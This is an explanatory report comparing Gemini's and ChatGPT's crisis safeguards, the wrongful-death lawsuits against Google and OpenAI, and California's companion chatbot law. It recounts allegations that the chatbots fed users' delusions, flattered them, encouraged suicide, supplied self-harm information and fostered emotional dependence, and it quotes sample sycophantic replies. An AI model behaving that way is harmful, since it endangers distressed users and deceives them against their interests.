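# Crisis safeguards in Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT compared

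## What did Google announce in April 2026, and what had OpenAI already done?

Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT are general-purpose chatbots. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from very large amounts of text how to reply to almost anything a user types. Some people turn to them in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company called this an initial analysis of events that are rare and hard to measure. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so the same rate would mean about 1.5 million people a week. Crisis safeguards are the measures a company takes so that its chatbot recognizes these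 users, avoids making things worse and directs them to human help.

Google announced a set of crisis safeguards for Gemini on April 7, 2026, a month after a Florida family sued the company over the death of a man who had used the chatbot. The announcement, *An update on our mental health work* by Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), covers crisis support, funding for hotlines, the model's behavior and younger users. Megan Jones Bell is Google's clinical director for consumer and mental health, and Laurie Richardson is its vice president for trust and safety.

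Gemini's crisis support has two panels for two levels of concern. When a conversation suggests that a user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a redesigned "Help is available" module, a panel of support resources that Google developed with clinical experts. For a potential crisis involving suicide or self-harm, it shows a "one-touch" interface with options to call, text or chat with a crisis hotline or visit its website. The option to reach professional help then stays visible for the rest of the conversation. This matters because a hotline number inside an ordinary reply scrolls out of sight as the chat goes on.

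In the second part of the announcement, Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, committed $30 million over three years to help hotlines around the world take on more people. Google is also expanding its work with ReflexAI, which trains staff and volunteers for difficult conversations by having them practice on AI simulations. Google is providing $4 million in direct funding and adding Gemini to ReflexAI's training tools.

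Jones Bell and Richardson write that Google designs Gemini's replies to encourage people to seek help and to avoid validating urges to self-harm. They add that Google has trained Gemini not to agree with false beliefs, and to gently distinguish a person's experience from objective fact. For younger users, they list safeguards to stop Gemini from acting as a companion, claiming to be human, using language that simulates intimacy, or encouraging bullying.

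The one-touch interface and the funding were new in April 2026. The module was a redesign, so some version of it already existed. Hotline referrals were older still, since Google had said in March that Gemini referred the Florida man to a crisis hotline many times, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Mental Health Tools to Gemini Chatbot After Lawsuit* (2026). Google described the protections for minors as "existing". The training against false beliefs is harder to date, because Jones Bell and Richardson described it in the past tense without saying when it happened, and Insurance Journal noted that the company gave no further details of the process. Treating all four parts of the announcement as a response to the lawsuit would therefore credit April 2026 with work that Google had done earlier.

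### OpenAI's measures before and after April 2026

OpenAI had published a fuller account of its safeguards on August 26, 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language. Automated systems blocked replies that went against this training, and ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions.

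OpenAI acknowledged several failures in the same post. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent but, after many more messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented. Some harmful content got through because the blocking system underestimated how serious it was. The safeguards also didn't cover some risks, so if someone who had not slept for two nights cheerfully said they were invincible, ChatGPT might take this for play and encourage it. The company was still researching how to take a warning sign from one chat into account in the next.

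Several later measures answer to items on that list. In order, with Google's own steps included:

- September 2, 2025: OpenAI, which the parents of a 16-year-old had sued the week before, published a plan for the next 120 days. It had begun to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which apply safety guidelines more consistently by the company's account, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*.
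- September 16, 2025: the company set out its plans for age prediction, which means estimating from account and usage signals whether a user is under 18, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025).
- September 29, 2025: parental controls became available to all ChatGPT users. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours or turn off features such as memory. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) also describes the first safety notifications, messages that tell a parent that a teenager may be in danger.
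- October 3, 2025: OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with a version that it had retrained for sensitive conversations. The date comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and the results followed on October 27.
- January 20, 2026: age prediction began to reach ChatGPT's consumer plans, as OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains.
- February 27, 2026: the company said that it would soon let adults name someone to receive notifications, and that it was testing its models on long simulated conversations about mental health, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).
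- April 7, 2026: Google announced the redesigned module, the one-touch interface and the hotline funding.
- May 7, 2026: OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact. An adult user can choose another adult, who may receive a safety notification if the user seems to be in serious danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as an extension of the notifications for parents.
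- May 14, 2026: the company introduced safety summaries, short and temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from earlier conversations into a later one, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).
- July 13, 2026: OpenAI widened the notifications for parents, who now also hear if the company bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The notice stands at the top of OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the parental controls page.
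- August 18, 2026: the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections on by default. It applies to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds parent notifications about eating disorders.
- September 23, 2026: OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open set of tests for replies in realistic mental health conversations. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped to develop it.
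- November 2026: code in Google's Android software pointed to two features that Google had not released, daily time limits for children and alerts to parents about self-harm.
- December 1, 2026: Google presented a Gemini-powered assistant that helps parents adjust its Family Link controls, in *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier*, by Brooks (2026). It is a convenience for parents and has no crisis function.

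Trusted Contact and safety summaries came after Google's announcement, so a comparison as of April 7 should leave them out. By then, however, OpenAI had spoken publicly about Trusted Contact and had been researching the problem behind safety summaries since August 2025. The timeline does not include another idea from that month, a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach directly through ChatGPT.

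By April, ChatGPT had a way to involve a parent, which Gemini still lacked in November. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, reported that Gemini filters what it shows to children but has no way to report their chats to parents. The evidence that one is coming is two lines of text in an update to the Google app, which would tell a child that a parent will hear about chats "related to hurting yourself". Parents also can't limit how long a child uses Gemini, only allow or block it, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*. Companies do abandon features that have reached the code, so neither the parent alerts nor the timer counts as a safeguard yet.

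The long run of OpenAI entries should also be discounted somewhat, because it records what the company chose to publish, and OpenAI publishes a great deal. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 retraining made replies that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less frequent across several areas of mental health. On a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's written standard, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to draw bad replies, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in everyday use. But OpenAI also wrote the standard and ran the test. Google's April announcement has no such figures, which makes Gemini's progress harder to judge but doesn't show that it was smaller.

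### Where a safeguard can act

These measures work in the model's learned replies, in the software around the model, and among people outside the conversation.

Training shapes the model's replies. ChatGPT is trained to refer users who express suicidal intent to 988 (the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline) in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. Google's work on false beliefs is also a form of training. Unlike a fixed panel, a trained reply can respond to what the person wrote, but OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

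Classifiers are automated systems that sort messages or conversations by risk and are separate from the model that writes the replies. They can block a reply before the user sees it or start a review by staff. The software around the model also includes panels. ChatGPT's has the same heading as Google's, "Help is available", and gives the details of 988. Because a classifier is separate, it can catch a bad reply even when the model has strayed from its intended behavior. But a classifier set to react only to strong signals misses people at risk, and making it more sensitive produces more false positives, flagging people who are not at risk. Google has not explained whether a classifier or the Gemini model itself brings up the one-touch interface. Jones Bell and Richardson write only that Gemini "recognizes" a potential crisis.

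Hotline counselors, company reviewers, parents and Trusted Contacts can do things that software cannot, such as knock on a door, but someone or something has to alert them first. With Gemini's one-touch interface, the user has to reach out. OpenAI can send safety notifications without the user doing so, after a trained reviewer has looked at the case.

Suppose an adult has been chatting for hours and then writes that they see no reason to go on living. The model should respond with concern and suggest a helpline. If the long chat has weakened the effect of its training and it writes something harmful instead, a classifier may block the reply. A panel may also offer the helpline. If the person ignores the panel, the software can do little more, and someone else has to step in. On ChatGPT, a Trusted Contact can do so if the user chose one beforehand, the contact accepted the invitation, and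 a reviewer finds the case serious enough. Google has announced no equivalent for Gemini.

### Sycophancy and emotional reliance

Not every dangerous conversation contains a cry for help. Two slower problems recur in both companies' announcements.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. For example, a man might write, "They moved my desk today, so the whole office must be plotting against me." A sycophantic chatbot might answer, "You've noticed a pattern that most people would miss." A better reply would acknowledge that the move upset him and say that it is poor evidence of a plot. The sycophantic reply doesn't mention harm, so a filter for talk of self-harm would probably let it through, and preventing such replies depends mostly on the model's training.

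Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. For example, a woman might write, "I skipped my sister's birthday so we could keep talking," and the chatbot might reply, "I'm so glad you chose me." The warmth of this reply is a problem because it rewards her for staying away. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who prefers AI to people, the chatbot is friendly but explains that it is there to add to what other people give, not replace it.

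OpenAI made emotional reliance one of three focus areas when it retrained ChatGPT's default model, so the change reached adults as well as teenagers. It has since gone further for users under 18, and now wants ChatGPT to avoid romantic language with them and any suggestion that it has feelings. Google lists its protections against emotional dependence under younger users only. It is unclear from the announcement whether adults using Gemini get any of them, and the man at the center of the Florida lawsuit was 36.

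The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Not disclosed" marks a detail that is missing from the company announcements described above.

| | Gemini | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Recognition of a potential crisis, method not disclosed | Trained model and classifiers, with safety summaries across chats |
| Routing to help | One-touch interface to a hotline | Helplines and human-reviewed safety notifications, false positive rate not disclosed |
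| Minors | Limits on companion-like behavior, no alerts to parents | Age prediction, teen defaults and parental controls |
| Model behavior | Training against false beliefs, test results not disclosed | Retrained default model with OpenAI's own compliance scores |

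## What do the lawsuits allege, and what does the law require?

Most of what the public knows about how these safeguards performed in real emergencies comes from court papers, which are detailed but lopsided. The families' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and the companies respond with a figure or sentence they have selected. People who were steered to a hotline in time by a chatbot have no reason to sue. No trial has been reported in any of the cases below, so the plaintiffs' accounts remain allegations.

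### Gavalas v. Google

Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on March 4, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. His son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, had died by suicide on October 2, 2025. The family says Jonathan began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with shopping, writing and travel plans (Fortune, 2026). They say the chatbot's tone changed after he started using Gemini Live, a voice-based version (Bloomberg Law, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*). Time (2026) identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's latest at the time.

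The family alleges that Gemini persuaded him that it was a conscious superintelligence, that the two were in love, and that he had to help free it from captivity. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*, it also allegedly convinced him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. The family says that on September 29 he drove armed toward the Miami airport on a "mission" from the chatbot to intercept and destroy a truck. When the mission failed, Gemini allegedly urged him to end his life. CBS News reported that the complaint includes excerpts from the final conversations, in which he wrote that he was afraid of dying and the chatbot presented death as a way for the two to be together.

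The family's lawyers write that this "was not a malfunction". They claim that Google designed Gemini never to break character and to keep people engaged by making them emotionally dependent. If Gemini had malfunctioned, a better filter might catch the bad replies next time, but adding a hotline panel to a product that worked as Google intended would leave the cause of the harm in place.

Google replied that the conversation was fantasy role-play. Its spokesperson told the Miami Herald that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred the man to a crisis hotline "many times", and added that Google's models generally do well in such conversations but are not perfect. The family disputes the role-play account. According to the complaint, the man asked Gemini outright whether this was a role-playing experience, and it answered no.

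If Google's defense is accurate, the chatbot recognized danger at least some of the time and gave him a hotline number, but this safeguard did not prevent his death. Better detection would not have helped at those moments. The referrals also came from the same chatbot as the alleged delusion, so he had to weigh them against everything else it had told him. Google did not say how many referrals there were or when they came, so they may have come during the final conversations or weeks earlier. One death can't show how often referrals fail, but this one does show that counting them is a poor way to measure whether a user is safe.

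On May 13, 2026, Google asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the family's claims are framed as being about design but are really about what the chatbot wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Product liability law developed around physical goods, and Google says courts have refused to extend it to ideas and their effect on listeners, partly to avoid hard questions under the First Amendment, which protects speech. The plaintiffs responded on June 17 that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that the choices that made the product dangerous don't become protected expression just because it imitates language, according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). There was no reported ruling as of early December.

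Both sides have a point, because design is hard to separate from output. A memory feature or a rule about staying in character is a design choice, but it reaches the user only as words. If the judge accepts Google's framing, the family may never get to examine how Google built and tested the model, and outsiders would lose their best chance to find out.

Gavalas was the first wrongful death suit over Gemini, but an earlier one, filed by a family in October 2024 against the chatbot company Character.AI, also named Google as a defendant. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed one claim in a suit against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide but let most of the others proceed, including wrongful death (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). That decision doesn't bind the judge in California, but at least one court has found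 such claims strong enough to survive the stage that Gavalas has now reached.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. On the day they sued, OpenAI published an account of where its safeguards fell short. The *First Amended Complaint*, a later version of the suit by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024.

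The lawyers allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts, worked to displace his ties to his family and urged him to hide his thoughts from them. They say it gave him information about methods from January 2025. When he uploaded photographs that showed an injury, ChatGPT allegedly recognized a medical emergency but continued the conversation. As in Gavalas, the lawyers blame the product's design, citing a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, heightened sycophancy and constant efforts to prolong the conversation.

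Their most specific charge is that OpenAI loosened its own rules. They say ChatGPT at first had a rule to refuse to discuss self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, they say, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take extra care in risky situations.

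This doesn't fully match OpenAI's account of its history, which says it had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to such users with supportive language. There is also a good reason to drop flat refusals, since a person in distress who meets one may stop talking about it. The lawyers allege that OpenAI dropped them because they cut conversations short and so hurt engagement. They plead this motive "upon information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe it but don't know it at first hand. The wording and dates of the instructions should be much easier to verify than the motive.

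The complaint also alleges that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. The lawyers link the rise to the February change. The timing fits, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more, and more darkly, under either set of rules. The figures better support another of the family's claims, that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and did nothing to stop it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the original complaint alleged OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm.

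Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI, in its November 2025 answer, called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

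The two sides' numbers are compatible. If he was having 300 chats a day by April, the hundred or so referrals over seven months are fewer than one day's chats. ChatGPT could have referred him to help often even if nearly all of their exchanges were about other things. His earlier history matters for the legal question of causation, but it matters less for judging the safeguards, which are meant for people with such a history.

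### The other suits against OpenAI

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy in San Francisco coordinated 12 California cases, including Raine, as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Coordination puts cases that share questions of fact and law before one judge, but does not decide whether the allegations are true. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a judge to run them, which blocked any early challenge to the complaints.

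Seven of the plaintiffs or families had asked for coordination. Four of their cases concern a death, and the other three were brought by living plaintiffs over harm they say they suffered, so the proceeding covers more than suicide. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts, gave people information about how to harm themselves, and contributed to psychological decline.

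In a newer case, from July 2026, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Later that month, lawyers told the court that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to take years. In early August, the coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial date or settlement has been reported.

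Four more private suits followed on October 14, and the lawyers expect them to join the same proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer, in conversations that kept returning to the philosophical idea of "flourishing". KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the cases as still in progress on December 1. If the father is right, part of the harm came from conversations that a self-harm filter would be unlikely to flag.

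At least one case is running separately in federal court. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then died by suicide. Her heirs sued in state court and his estate sued in federal court, both alleging that ChatGPT fed his paranoid delusions. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to put the federal case on hold, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would settle everything in it (Daily Journal, 2026). The killing shows that people other than the user can be in danger, and a hotline panel on Soelberg's screen would have offered his mother no help.

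State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action filed on October 13 also concerns children's data.

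In their wrongful death claims, the families have to connect particular conversations to a particular death. The states, which allege deception, can focus on whether OpenAI's statements about safety were true, so the company's many posts about its safeguards could become evidence against it. Google has published far less, so opponents have less to check.

The suits provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The eight October complaints from the states share the same counsel and contain long identical passages. Edelson PC represents the Gavalas and Raine families and Adams's heirs, according to a separate Fortune article (2026). The petition for coordination describes ChatGPT's design in nearly the same words as the Raine complaint, and one of the three firms behind it, Tech Justice Law Project, also represented the Raines when they first sued, as Bloomberg Law reported.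 The repeated charge about design mostly shows that the lawyers share a theory. The chat logs are better evidence because they differ from case to case, but outsiders have seen only excerpts.

### Which safeguard would bear on which failure

The complaints describe several failures, and no single safeguard fixes them all. The table matches each failure to the two companies' current measures, but it doesn't show whether those measures work. A safeguard added later doesn't prove that the earlier product was defective.

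| Failure | Where it appears | Gemini | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed detection | Coordinated ChatGPT cases | Recognition of a potential crisis | Classifiers and safety summaries |
| Referral without effect | The companies' own replies in Gavalas and Raine | One-touch interface that stays visible | Helplines, then safety notifications |
| Reinforcement of delusion | Gavalas, the July 2026 suit, several coordinated cases | Training against false beliefs | Retrained default model |
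| Harmful information | Raine and other coordinated cases | Design meant not to suggest self-harm | Training to withhold it and classifiers that block replies |
| No alert to anyone | Emma v. Google, a November 2026 suit over a 13-year-old | None | Notifications to parents and Trusted Contacts |

The allegations about detection are the least clear. The lawyers for the coordinated plaintiffs write that ChatGPT often fails to detect acute distress. The Raines allege nearly the opposite, that OpenAI's systems detected the danger and nobody acted on it. A more sensitive classifier would help only with the first problem. The second calls for a rule about what OpenAI does after its systems flag a danger.

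In Gavalas, the alleged airport mission came three days before the user's death, and a panel that responds to talk of suicide or self-harm might not have appeared while he was planning it. Gemini's broader "Help is available" module might have appeared if the system had classified the conversation as a mental health problem rather than as fiction. Training the model not to go along with false beliefs would have taken effect earlier than either panel, and by the family's account he needed that measure most.

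An alert to another person might have helped Adam Raine, whose parents could today link their account to his. It seems less likely to have helped Jonathan Gavalas, an adult who would have had to choose a Trusted Contact himself on ChatGPT. His family says he came to believe his father was a foreign agent. Someone who believed that would be unlikely to name his father as his contact, or to keep him if he had named him earlier.

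### What California's companion chatbot law requires

California is the first state to have written some of these safeguards into law with specific protections for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on October 13, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Both Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas died before then. The law applies to an "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, and it imposes these duties:

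- **Crisis protocol.** An operator may not let the chatbot engage with users at all unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish the details on its website.
- **Disclosure.** If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human, the operator must state clearly that it is not. The operator must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
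- **Known minors.** When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI. During continuing interactions it must also remind them, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
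- **Reporting.** From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal ideation. The office will post data from the reports online. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and damages of $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. Damages could be very large if a court counted every conversation held without a proper protocol, but would usually be modest if it counted one violation per user.

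The statute requires the operator to maintain a crisis protocol, but it doesn't require the protocol to succeed. A company whose chatbot produces a terrible reply despite a genuine protocol could argue that it complied. A plaintiff would answer that a protocol "for preventing" such content has to do more than show a phone number, because the statute lists referral as only one part of it. On that reading, even many referrals would not excuse the conversations alleged in Gavalas. The statute doesn't require human review or notifying relatives, and it has no rule about reinforcing delusions.

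The reporting duty has a similar weakness. The number of referrals will rise both when a system identifies more people in danger and when it refers the same person repeatedly. By OpenAI's account of Raine, one teenager would have added more than 100 referrals to the total. The law doesn't require companies to report how many people contacted a hotline after a referral. Even so, the reports should provide the first official figures of this kind for any company the law covers.

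### Does the law cover Gemini and ChatGPT?

The answer depends on how the statute defines a companion chatbot. It defines one as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user’s social needs", for example by having humanlike features and being able to sustain a relationship over many interactions. The statute exempts some video game characters and simple voice assistants, as well as bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help.

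That wording suggests the law covers Gemini and ChatGPT, because the test is what a system can do, whatever its maker intended, and people plainly use both for more than productivity. OpenAI has made emotional reliance a focus of its training, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that ChatGPT can't meet anyone's social needs. Before the bill became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the wording could reach chatbots with a mainly business purpose if people can also use them for companionship. A firm that advises businesses has some incentive to describe risks broadly, but its reading follows the text closely. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) likewise describes the exemption as limited to chatbots used "solely" for business purposes.

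Read literally, the definition covers almost any fluent chatbot with a memory, so the companies can argue that this reading makes the word "companion" redundant. A court might conclude that legislators who wanted to regulate every assistant would have said so. Google could add that it trains Gemini not to act as a companion, although its April announcement made that promise only for younger users. The text seems to me the stronger guide, but no reported decision has settled the point. Emma v. Google may lead to one, because the family's suit includes a claim under this law, according to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026). Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reported that the case has since moved to federal court.

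### Other law that applies

New York also has a companion chatbot law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists it with California's among the first such laws to pass, and notes that California's drew particular attention because it lets injured people sue. Whether New York's law covers general assistants likewise depends on how it defines a companion.

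Older, broader laws apply to both companies whatever the answer. The families rely on product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a dangerous design or for failing to warn of a known risk. In a strict liability claim, they don't have to prove that the company was careless. They also plead negligence, which does require proof of carelessness, and the Raines add a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Montana's suit against OpenAI includes claims under state privacy law. Senate Bill 243 leaves these laws in place, stating that its duties are in addition to those in other laws. A jury could therefore still find a chatbot defective even if the company published the protocol, issued the referrals and filed the reports that California requires.

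## How does each chatbot detect a user in danger?

A crisis protocol can help only the users whom the system recognizes as in danger, and many people in danger don't say so plainly. Clinicians who assess suicide risk listen for hints as well as open statements. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes two common themes in the hints, both of which a person can express without mentioning death: feeling like a burden on others and feeling cut off from them.

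Past behavior predicts suicide better than any choice of words. Clinicians therefore ask about earlier attempts and self-harm, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Risk also rises and falls, sometimes within a single conversation. But a chatbot may read hours of private writing that few clinicians ever see, and it can ask when a message is unclear. Crisis hotlines use a method called "question, persuade, refer" to train ordinary people to ask directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots could fill that role.

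### Gemini's two triggers

Gemini has two panels with different thresholds. The "Help is available" module has the lower one and appears when a conversation "might signal" a need for mental health information. The one-touch interface requires signs of a potential suicide or self-harm crisis. Tolomia (2026), in *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot*, likewise treats the module as the response to conversations that touch on mental health but show less urgent signs.

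Google has published no examples of what triggers the module or the one-touch interface, so we can only guess where the line between them falls. A student who asks how to tell burnout from depression would presumably see the module, and one who writes "everyone would be better off without me" should see the one-touch interface. "I can't do this anymore" could trigger either, or neither if the student means a chemistry assignment.

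In the announcement, Jones Bell and Richardson also write that Google has been training Gemini to help recognize when a person may be in "an acute mental health situation" and to direct that person to real-world help. They don't define the phrase, which could cover psychosis or mania as well as suicide. The model itself seems to do at least part of the detecting, although "help recognize" could mean that a separate classifier is also involved.

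If the model that writes the replies also judges whether there is a crisis, one mistake can prevent both a safe reply and a panel. Google described the conversation in Gavalas as fantasy role-play. A model that has come to treat a chat as fiction may also treat the user's fear of dying as part of the story, making both safeguards unlikely. A separate classifier reads the same text and could make the same error, but it has not taken part in weeks of role-play.

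Saltz and Leibowicz compared what six AI companies had made public by February 2026, in what they call a non-comprehensive survey. Under the earlier Gemini policy they summarize, when the system flags a prompt as having a high probability of self-harm or suicide, the model redirects the user to crisis resources and doesn't continue the conversation. Google's April announcement implies that the conversation continues, with the hotline option still in view. Either Google changed its approach in between or the two documents cover different cases.

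The same survey lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model and its testing. The only safeguard the survey gives for Gemini is safety filtering for "dangerous" content, a category that includes self-harm. Its entry for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, by comparison, lists a dedicated suicide and self-harm classifier that brings up a crisis banner.

Google's April announcement gives no threshold for either trigger, no error rates and no test results. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, asked who decides that a user is in crisis, and how. He also wanted proof that developers follow clinically validated guidelines, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*. The announcement says that clinical experts helped develop the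 module, but that doesn't show that the module appears at the right moments.

Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* found that the teen version of Gemini responded helpfully to short prompts that made a mental health condition obvious, but not in longer exchanges. It also failed to connect a series of related symptoms. Google's newer training may have improved this, but the company has released nothing showing by how much.

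### ChatGPT's layers

OpenAI has described its detection in more detail. It has several layers, and each one looks at the conversation for a different purpose.

The innermost layer is the model that writes the replies. To train it, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. In October 2025 OpenAI also made its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, more explicit about indirect signals of self-harm. A spokesperson later said that the training covers indirect cues, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). This layer has the best chance of picking up a hint, because the model has to work out what the user means in order to reply.

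The next layer uses classifiers. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”* describes ChatGPT's moderation system, usually invisible to the user, in which another AI model reads the chat text and can end the conversation. OpenAI blocks replies more strictly for minors and for people who use ChatGPT without logging in.

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that this classifier had underestimated the severity of some content. A classifier of this kind typically gives each text a score, and the company chooses how high the score must be before the system acts. If a dangerous text scores too low, the system misses it. OpenAI responded by adjusting the thresholds, but a lower threshold produces more false positives, such as a nurse's question about a patient or a passage from a novel.

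The Raine family claims that OpenAI flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and did nothing, according to Ars Technica. Blocking can stop a bad reply, but a worrying message from the user needs a different response, such as a notification, and OpenAI had no notifications to send in early 2025.

The third layer sends sensitive messages to a different model. ChatGPT uses software called a router to examine each prompt and pick the model best suited to answer it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) explains that the September 2025 plan in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) required an upgraded router that could detect acute distress and pass the prompt to a reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer.

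Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave more details in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). The router works message by message and switches models only temporarily, so a single sad remark doesn't change which model answers the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. But a person in crisis doesn't sound desperate in every message. If someone writes about wanting to die and then asks what time the pharmacy closes, a router that weighed only the latest message might send the second question back to the ordinary model. Turley didn't say how much of the earlier conversation the router considers. This possible weakness matters less if the ordinary model also handles crises well, and OpenAI retrained that model a few days later.

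In ChatGPT's outermost layer of detection, automated monitoring searches for talk of self-harm that indicates a serious safety concern, and trained reviewers then decide whether to send a safety notification. In August 2025, OpenAI had described human review only for users who planned to harm others. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny group handling the newer reviews can't keep up with millions of messages.

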